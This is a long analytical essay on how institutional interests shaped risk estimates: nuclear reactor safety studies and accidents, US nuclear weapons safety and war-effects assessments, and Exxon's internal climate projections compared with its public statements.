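The AEC had already seen how badly an interested party could misjudge a small probability. Its staff had asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when it was needed after an ordinary disturbance. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds of such an accident below 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at a General Electric reactor in Alabama failed to go fully in during a planned shutdown. The failure was only partial, but even that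 should have been almost inconceivable if General Electric's estimate was right.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment on nuclear plants. No commercial American reactor had melted, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the chance of a meltdown from past accidents. They instead calculated it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough for those rates to be measured.

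The analysts started with something going wrong, such as a large pipe breaking, and drew an *event tree* of what might follow. In the report's simplified example, what happens after the break depends on the electricity supply, the emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. Each either works or fails, which gives sixteen possible sequences. The cooling pumps can't run without electricity, so the analysts could strike out every sequence in which the power failed and the pumps worked. Impossible combinations like this made up about half the tree. To find the probability of a remaining sequence, they multiplied the chance of the pipe break by the chance of each later success or failure. If the break had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and the emergency cooling failed one in every 100 times it was needed, the chance of both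 would be one in a million a year.

But whole cooling systems had hardly ever failed, so the analysts had to work out that 1 in 100 from the failure rates of smaller parts. They used a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. A plant's safety equipment needs alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to control them. Losing either disables the equipment, so the analysts could roughly add the two probabilities, and two chances of 1 in 1,000 would make 1 in 500. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's diesel generators. It is lost only if both fail, so the analysts multiplied those probabilities. They continued down the tree until they reached parts, or human actions, whose failure rates they could find, often in the records of coal-fired power stations and chemical works.

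Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only when the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails once in 100 attempts. If nothing connects the failures, the generators will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they will fail together about once in 1,000. Engineers call failures of this kind common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team spent much of its effort looking for such causes, and often raised its estimates as a result.

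Many of the failure rates could have been wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The team had a computer repeat the calculation with values drawn from those ranges to see how much the result changed. The probabilities of the sequences that melted the core added up to about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980.

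Most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, according to the study. The team combined the possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data. With 100 reactors operating, they estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people. The executive summary gave the same odds for a meteorite killing that many. The worst accident considered would kill 3,300 people.

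Those comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. The *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, lists the study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over fifty years. The executive summary explained this in a footnote and discussed later cancers separately, but a reader who looked only at the charts would miss most of the deaths.

The study also produced a result its sponsors had not wanted. They had gone ahead with it in 1973 partly because Rasmussen's rough first estimate fitted the old belief that a serious meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the giant pipe breaks that had dominated earlier safety reviews. The AEC's interest shows in how the summary framed these findings,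 but it did not prevent the analysts from reaching them.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

When the NRC published the final report in October 1975, its chairman called it "soundly based and impressive". Representative Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included a scientist from the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who doubted some of the industry's claims.

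Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticized how Rasmussen's team had used it. They said the team had too little data, used poor statistics and handled common-cause failures badly. The team had also tended to overstate the risk by leaving out operators' ability to improvise, as workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did in 1975 after a fire disabled much of their safety equipment. The reviewers therefore couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margin of error was much too narrow. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

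The reviewers were harsher about the procedure. They found that Rasmussen's report was too hard to follow for outsiders to check properly, and that his staff had evaded some sound criticisms. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the report.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, mainly to compare dangers or designs.

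The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, were too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity reached the public.

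The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident WASH-1400 had warned about. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules took too little account of both dangers. The NRC had a useful ranking of risks but had been slow to use it. American plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) by then. At WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. One event can't refute an estimate, but it gave people good reason to suspect that the true figure was higher.

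After the accident, the NRC used Rasmussen's findings much more. When it drafted a successor to the study in 1989, it ordered an outside peer review because it thought the new study's credibility was critical.

### How to count the meltdowns

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, nearly 5,000 of them in the United States. At a rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the worldwide record should include about one. The actual number depends on how meltdowns are counted.

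| Basis of the count | Meltdowns | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors worldwide, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| United States only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |

Defenders of the estimates leave out Chernobyl because WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors and the Soviet design was very different. They count Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. They also point out that owners have improved their plants since 1979. Critics reply that each melted core is a separate source of radiation. They also want to count partial meltdowns at early power reactors, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

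If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8%. The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the figure was too low, perhaps by a factor of two to five. The absence of a meltdown in 4,000 American reactor-years since 1979 doesn't settle the matter either. The chance of such a record is about 82% at a rate of 1 in 20,000, and still about 37% at 1 in 4,000.

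Newer predictions are even harder to check. Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million a year, so a fleet of 400 would average one such accident every 5,000 years. In a footnote to the Lewis review, von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in odds well below the upper limit set by operating experience. No later evidence has removed that doubt, since a meltdown could still have a cause that the analysts left out.

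### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together much longer than the United States did. Until 2012, its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry during their careers.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year a government panel of seismologists warned that an earthquake large enough to cause a tsunami could strike anywhere along the deep trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could hit the plant with waves of up to 15.7 metres. The company's managers thought the warning too uncertain to justify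 building defences, and asked the tsunami committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, on which power companies were well represented, to study it further.

TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site. It disabled nearly all the backup generators and the switchgear that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down. In a common-cause failure like this one, multiplying the separate failure probabilities of each system gives a far too low estimate of the risk.

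In 2012 an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima disaster man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and described regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. A long loss of all power had destroyed the reactors. As one example of capture, the inquiry found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, another official safety body, had asked the power companies to help write the reasons why plants need not prepare for such a loss.

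Japanese courts have been less sure that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami. Three former executives were tried for negligence and acquitted because the judges did not consider the seismologists' warning reliable enough to have required shutting the plant. One of the three died in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in 2025. A criminal conviction requires much more certainty than a company needs when deciding whether to build a wall or move its generators uphill, and TEPCO had nearly three years to do either.

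The Fukushima disaster was avoidable even with a weak regulator. The Onagawa plant, run by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of similar height. Tohoku Electric had chosen decades earlier to build it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. Tohoku Electric and TEPCO answered to the same conflicted agency, so the outcomes differed because of how seriously each company took the evidence of past tsunamis without being forced to.

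### How assessments keep their credibility after accidents

The sociologist John Downer thinks that the search for culprits after a reactor accident can itself protect the risk assessments. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), he argues that nobody can calculate the chance of a reactor disaster as precisely as governments assume. He identifies four arguments that allow officials to keep relying on such calculations, even though accidents should have made their limits obvious.

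After a nuclear accident, people can defend risk assessment in several ways. They can say that the estimate did not really fail, for instance because the engineers had never claimed that the plant could survive such a large wave. They can treat the accident as irrelevant elsewhere, as Western officials did when they blamed Chernobyl on Soviet design. They can also say that the calculation was sound but somebody broke the rules, or admit that it was wrong and say that they have since corrected it.

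The Kurokawa report accused Japan's regulators of collusion, but its English preface also traced the disaster to Japanese culture. On this view, the preface made it easy for foreign regulators to conclude that their own plants were safe. Downer argues that an assessment should already allow for careless operators and captured regulators, because real plants have both.

Some of the excuses are true. Chernobyl did lack a containment building like those in the West, and American regulators did change their rules after Three Mile Island. An excuse is more credible when assessors had identified the weakness before the accident, as Rasmussen's team had with small leaks and human error. General Electric could not say the same of its estimate of 1 in 400 trillion. Downer's argument is strongest against using a tiny probability to prove that a plant is safe, and much weaker against using the same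 analysis to decide which valve to fix first.

### The United States since May 2025

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed several executive orders meant to speed up reactor construction. In one, he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of its caution. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had already required the NRC in 2024 to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

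Another order concerned experimental reactors. The Department of Energy had overseen a small number of these on government property, while the NRC dealt with commercial ones. The order led to a pilot programme that put a group of commercial designs under the department and called for at least three to be running by 4 July 2026. In January, NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the department had rewritten its safety orders and shared them with the companies but not with the public. The new versions cut some 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, including requirements on security and groundwater. They also raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation.

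NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department published the orders the next month, after NPR had filed a Freedom of Information Act request. Around the same time, the department created an exemption for advanced reactors from the usual environmental reviews. According to Common Dreams' *Making America Unsafe Again*, the department said it would still draw on earlier reviews of similar technologies.

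ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after he had spoken up for the agency's independence, and that more than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office. At a meeting that summer, Department of Energy lawyer Seth Cohen told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The remark shows what one official expected but isn't evidence of how the NRC has ruled on any reactor.

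In March 2026, Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* described an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40% while keeping the resident inspectors at each plant. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight rules. Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that on 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies seeking commercial licences rely on analyses and test data from the Department of Energy and the Department of War.

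Supporters say that the old system made new reactors too slow and expensive to build, and that coal and gas plants keep polluting the air during the delay. The Department of Energy says it is removing unnecessary rules without endangering safety. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, argues that soaring demand for electricity requires faster licensing, and he defends the agency's autonomy in *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026). Many of the new reactors are also far smaller than the ones that melted down at Fukushima, so they hold less radioactive material.

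Critics say the AEC's double mandate has returned. The Department of Energy now promotes the experimental reactors, writes their safety rules and decides whether they meet them, under a deadline from the president. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that Fukushima followed years of collusion and of company "self-inspections" that missed safety problems. Hanson objected to the secrecy with which standards were relaxed, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that even a small reactor could have a severe accident.

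Both sides can cite the lack of operating experience. Lyman considers it a reason for stricter review before construction, since most of the new designs have existed only on paper. But test reactors could supply the failure data that Lewis and colleagues found missing in 1978. The October rule will weaken the independent check less if the NRC's remaining staff examine the department's data themselves than if they accept its judgement that the reactors are safe.

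## Nuclear-armed states and the effects of their own weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories also designed America's nuclear weapons. Outsiders found it harder to check estimates about weapons than about reactors, because the government kept the designs, accident reports and war plans secret. Much of the evidence about how good those estimates were comes from documents the government released decades later.

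A nuclear-armed state wants a weapon that always explodes on command and never explodes otherwise. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The final switch* that these two demands can conflict. A device that blocks an accidental explosion might also block an intended one, and an extra step before launch takes time in a crisis. The officers responsible for readiness therefore had a reason to resist safety measures, although none of them wanted an accident.

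### The bombs that fell on Goldsboro

Crews kept the nuclear material in early bombs apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States began replacing these bombs with sealed weapons that were always fully assembled. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, wanted some of its aircraft armed and ready at all times. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show how officials described the danger. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms would have to operate first. That August an officer told President Dwight Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero".

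Sandia, the laboratory that worked on the weapons' electrical and safety systems, was less confident. A 1959 study, apparently by Carl Carlson, a young physicist there, put the chance of a spontaneous explosion at 1 in 100 million, but this left out human error. Carlson relied on the armed services for accident records, which they were reluctant to hand over. He thought a weapon kept ready for use could never be absolutely safe, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages". He also warned that an accident could turn the public against nuclear weapons or look like the start of a war, so the military had its own reasons to be careful.

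On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The breakup pulled out safety pins that a crew would normally have removed on purpose. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through the normal steps towards an explosion until it reached a switch still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute and was further from exploding, but the impact turned its switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside.

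In 1969 the Sandia safety expert Parker Jones wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe in North Carolina, and that the bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his memo, which became public in 2013 after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it. Until then the public had mostly heard the military's version. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Nearly Nuked North Carolina*, the military insisted for years that the bombs were never in danger of exploding.

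Jones counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports. The switch arguably worked as its designers intended, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. The accident also exposed a mistake in the Joint Chiefs' reasoning, because a disintegrating aircraft can set off several of their four mechanisms at once, a common-cause failure. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert flights only in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium.

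### Sandia's campaign for safer weapons

After those crashes, officials set the maximum acceptable yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, or about 1 in 10 billion per weapon. Setting this limit was much easier than showing that the stockpile met it.

In 1974 Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter arguing that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. William Stevens, a longtime Sandia safety official, described what followed in a declassified history published by the National Security Archive (2022). Sandia's staff showed defence officials a board mounted with pieces of burned and crushed weapon hardware. Some officials were furious, because they took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. Stevens called the response of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy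 Commission "mostly delaying actions".

A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could calculate how likely some accident conditions were to set off a weapon, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. Because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened, senior officials decided they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. But sealed weapons had been in service for less than twenty years. Even with a yearly risk of 1%, ten thousand times the official limit, there would have been about an 82% chance of twenty years without an explosion (0.99^20).

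Sandia's experts kept pressing and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some improvements, but the same four weapons still worried Sandia in the 1980s. By then, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert was also in dispute. Senior officials in the Pentagon and the Energy Department avoided questions about its safety until Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

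The engineers could keep up this campaign partly because they worked for a different institution from the officers they criticised. Raising a danger could even help an insider's career. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that the Navy's safeguards against an unauthorised missile launch were inadequate. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes, and Shay got a pay rise. Sandia also had an interest in modifying weapons, since this would create work for its engineers, but the burned hardware was still persuasive evidence, and the Goldsboro accident had already shown that the danger was real.

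No US weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the 1958 estimates may have been right about the outcome, but the officials who made them had no good basis for saying that the probability was close to zero. In 2001 Stevens wrote that the public should realise such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". He had tried to keep his history at a low enough classification for people across the weapons programme to read, but the Energy Department classified it as secret. The Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a censored version in 2022.

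### Fire in the war plans

Officials who want to keep weapons on alert have an obvious reason to play down accidents. Their interest in estimates of wartime damage is less obvious, since the military wants its weapons to be destructive. Yet Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* found that US planners underestimated that damage for decades. They calculated blast damage but ignored the fires that the heat of the explosion would start, although with modern weapons the fires often do much more damage. By Eden's account, the true destruction could be two to five times what the plans predicted, and the United States built more and larger warheads than its own plans required.

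Eden, a researcher at Stanford, attributes the focus on blast rather than fire to organisational routine. Before the Second World War, American air planners had committed to precision bombing of particular targets, such as factories. They needed to know how much blast would wreck a target, and they became very good at predicting this. They kept the same approach after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where fires had caused massive damage. As their blast predictions improved, estimates of fire damage looked less reliable by comparison. Experts outside the military also concentrated on blast.

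The omission also suited the armed services. If each warhead appears to destroy less, a given list of targets requires more warheads, and nuclear war looks somewhat less terrible. The focus on blast was older than nuclear weapons, so this interest can't explain how it began, but it may help explain why it lasted. An error that left the Air Force with too few bombs would probably have attracted attention sooner than one that justified a larger arsenal.

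A comparison with other countries could test whether routine or interest better explains why planners ignored fire damage. British crews had deliberately burned German cities during the Second World War, so if routine was the main cause, British nuclear planners should have been more likely to count fire damage. If they also ignored it, the case for interest would be stronger. Eden concedes in *Response to My Critics* that she did no archival research on Britain and that what retired Russian generals told her was unclear.

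A planner could defend leaving out fire damage on the grounds that a commander needs to be sure a target will be destroyed, and fires depend on weather and on what is available to burn. Counting only the reliable effect is cautious for that purpose. But an estimate of deaths that leaves out fire treats an uncertain amount as zero, so it errs toward undercounting them.

Some specialists rejected the whole account. A hostile review in Physics Today, *Whole World on Fire*, accused Eden and her collaborator Theodore Postol of presenting well-known facts as though someone had hidden them. But Eden's explanation does not require a conspiracy. If experts already knew how destructive the fires would be, it is even more striking that planners left them out of the war plans. According to the publisher's summary of Eden's book, planners nearly included fire in the early 1990s.

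### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war could rise into the upper atmosphere and block most sunlight for weeks or months. Rain soon washes out smoke near the ground, but smoke in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. The scientists estimated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Harvests would then fail even in countries that had stayed out of the war, and a state that launched a large attack might starve its own people even if nobody fired back.

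The finding that a nuclear attack could cause severe cooling was awkward for governments that relied on the threat of such an attack. In a 1985 report to Congress, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that severe cooling was possible but stressed how uncertain it was. He argued that this possibility strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which the administration already supported. The uncertainty was real, and later in the 1980s other scientists used more detailed climate models and found milder cooling, which some of them compared to autumn instead of winter.

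The US government largely lost interest in nuclear winter after the 1980s, according to a 2024 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study summarised in defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*. Uncertainty about a possible global famine would normally be a reason for more research. University scientists continued the work. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes a 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues as a replay of the 1983 calculation with modern climate models. Better climate models can't settle the dispute on their own, because researchers still have to assume how much smoke the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

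### What the National Academies could not quantify

In the defence budget law for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the evidence again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's warheads, paid for the study. The Academies' committee saw classified information during the first phase of its work, then published an unclassified review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

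Its members concluded that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. They also judged it more plausible that states would use about half their arsenals than all of them. They proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. They did no modelling and did not work out the scenarios' effects, so their report doesn't show whether a war with 400 warheads would cause a famine.

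The effects are hard to predict because the uncertainties build on one another. Scientists would have to know which places the warheads would hit, what would burn there, and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Materials in modern cities differ from those that burned in the 1940s, and nobody knows how well firefighters could work afterwards. Scientists would then have to estimate the effects on climate and crops, and how governments and markets would behave during a food shortage. The committee considered the fires and the human response especially uncertain, and recommended a coordinated programme in which different research groups would compare their models.

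The government's influence is easiest to see in the question Congress asked. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) quotes its request for a study of "non-fallout atmospheric effects", which excluded radioactive fallout. Congress may have had an innocent reason, since scientists had studied fallout for longer, but the resulting review omitted one of the best-known dangers of nuclear war. The committee also recommended that the NNSA convene experts to write more realistic war scenarios. The agency has access to people who know how the military would fight, but it would then help choose the scenarios that everyone else's models start from.

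At the study's launch, held jointly by the NNSA and the Academies, the committee advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice is sensible for estimating the most likely result, but unlikely extremes can account for most of the expected loss from a catastrophic risk. The committee still acknowledged extreme outcomes, writing that cooling might last for decades.

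### The UN's independent panel

Ireland and New Zealand led a group of countries that wanted an assessment that no nuclear-armed state controlled. On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, to establish a panel of 21 scientists under the resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States had abstained in committee on 1 November and did not vote in the Assembly.

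In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, the British ambassador, David Riley, argued that everyone already knew how terrible a nuclear war would be and that the panel could produce no new evidence. He also objected to the panel's cost and called its aims ill-defined. In June 2025, the National Academies committee found large gaps in the science. Riley addressed only whether a nuclear war would be a disaster, and one can be certain of that without knowing whether it would starve people on other continents.

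British officials may also have urged other NATO members to vote against the panel, according to unnamed UN sources cited in *Stop hobbling UN research on nuclear war impacts, scientists tell UK government* (2024), a press release from the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility. If so, they had limited success. Of the NATO members, nine voted for the panel, twenty abstained, and only Britain and France opposed it.

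The UN invited applications and nominations from governments, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced his choices for the panel in July 2025. Under the General Assembly's terms, members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, free from political influence. They can still have a stake in the answer. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* notes that one member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that he hoped to show nuclear-armed states that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", a claim the panel is supposed to assess. Including members with opposing interests may still be better than including only one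 side, provided that they publish how they reached their conclusions.

The panel first met in September 2025, and its chair, Ana María Cetto, addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee the following month. She is due to brief the Assembly again during the session that opened in September 2026. The final report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel can examine fallout and commission its own modelling, which the American committee did not do. But the resolution only encourages governments to share data, so the panel will have to guess which cities would burn unless nuclear-armed states reveal more about their targets.

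## Oil companies and governments assessing climate change

Oil companies profit from fuels that cause most of global warming, and many governments depend on those fuels for revenue or cheap energy. Both have helped decide what the public hears about the danger. Although nobody can test an estimate of nuclear winter without a nuclear war, the world has warmed for long enough to test what an oil company's scientists predicted in the 1970s and 1980s.

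### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 2015 journalists uncovered documents in which scientists at Exxon (ExxonMobil since its 1999 merger with Mobil) had warned executives as early as 1977 of "potentially catastrophic" warming. To find out how accurate the scientists were, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. Seven memos and five papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections detailed enough to test. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

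Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Their simpler comparison used warming per decade. But a climate model needs a forecast of emissions, so even a good model will give the wrong temperature if people burn more or less fuel than forecast. Their other comparison therefore used warming for a given *radiative forcing*, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap.

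For carbon dioxide, the forcing in watts per square metre is 5.35 × ln(*C*₁/*C*₀), where *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the starting and final concentrations. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million gives a forcing of about 1.0, and a doubling gives 3.7. A model that predicts 0.5°C of warming for the smaller rise therefore implies about 1.9°C for a doubling (0.5 × 3.7 / 1.0). Comparing this figure with the same calculation for the observed record shows whether the model had the climate's response right, even if emissions grew more slowly than expected.

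Ten of the 16 projections were accurate on warming per decade (63%), and 12 were accurate after the adjustment for forcing (75%). Some documents gave several projections for different levels of emissions. If each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 were accurate on warming per decade (83%) and 9 of 12 after the adjustment (75%). Four of the six projections that were inaccurate on warming per decade predicted too little warming, an error that would suit an oil company. But the three graphs or tables that were inaccurate after the adjustment all predicted too much.

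A vague projection can pass this test because its margin of error is wide, so Supran and colleagues also compared each projection with a forecast of no change. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model predicted 0.15°C, the model's error is a quarter of the no-change forecast's, and its skill score is 75%. The company's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. A set of 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%. The earliest company projection, from 1977, was much too high and did worse than a forecast of no change once it was adjusted for forcing. On average, the company predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, and the outside scientists predicted 0.19°C.

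Exxon's financial interest therefore doesn't seem to have distorted its scientists' estimates, probably partly because the company wanted them for its own use. A 1982 projection, in a briefing marked as proprietary, came from forecasting by its corporate planning department, and planners deciding where to invest need accurate forecasts, even if they are unwelcome. Academic co-authors and journal reviewers also checked some of the work. However, the sample includes only the internal documents that have become public, and unreleased memos might contain less accurate projections.

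### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues compared the work of Exxon's scientists with the company's later public statements.

| Subject | Company scientists | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of climate models | Average warming of 0.20°C per decade, with an uncertainty of about 21% | In 1999 chief executive Lee Raymond called the models "completely unproven" |
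| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company said uncertainty still prevented objective measurement of the human role |
| A coming ice age | In 1977, a warning that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | In 2001 a press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling |
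| Carbon that people could emit from 2015 to 2100 while limiting warming to about 2°C | 251 to 716 billion tonnes, against a recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion | No known warning to investors or the public |

ExxonMobil rejected the study. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that those who talk about how "Exxon knew" were wrong in their conclusions, and the company has accused critics of presenting honest internal debates about policy as a disinformation campaign. ExxonMobil had won a case in New York in 2019, according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The judge found no proof that the company had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, but he did not rule on what it had told the public about climate science.

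A better defence of the company is that it did not keep all of its research secret, since five of the twelve documents were scientific papers that anyone could read. The phrase "Exxon knew" can also suggest more certainty than anyone had in 1982, when academic scientists were still debating how fast the world would warm. But by 1999 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had announced that it could detect a human influence on the climate, at about the time Exxon's scientists had expected this to become possible, so Raymond's statement is much harder to defend than caution in 1982 would have been.

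Supran and his two colleagues have interests of their own. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly criticised ExxonMobil, helped to pay for their study. However, their scoring method and the original graphs are public, so ExxonMobil's scientists could repeat the calculation.

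Outside scientists were publishing much the same projections, so people did not need Exxon's memos to learn that the world would warm. Exxon's selective disclosure, a practice economists have modelled, did harm because a company with real expertise publicly supported doubts its own experts did not share. Its accurate estimates did not lead it to reduce the danger either. Supran and colleagues say it helped run lobbying and propaganda campaigns to delay climate policy.

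Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate damage or deception. The Supreme Court scheduled arguments for 5 October 2026 in a suit by Boulder County, Colorado, against Suncor and ExxonMobil, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026). The case concerns liability under state law, so it could decide whether many of the other suits can continue.

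### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

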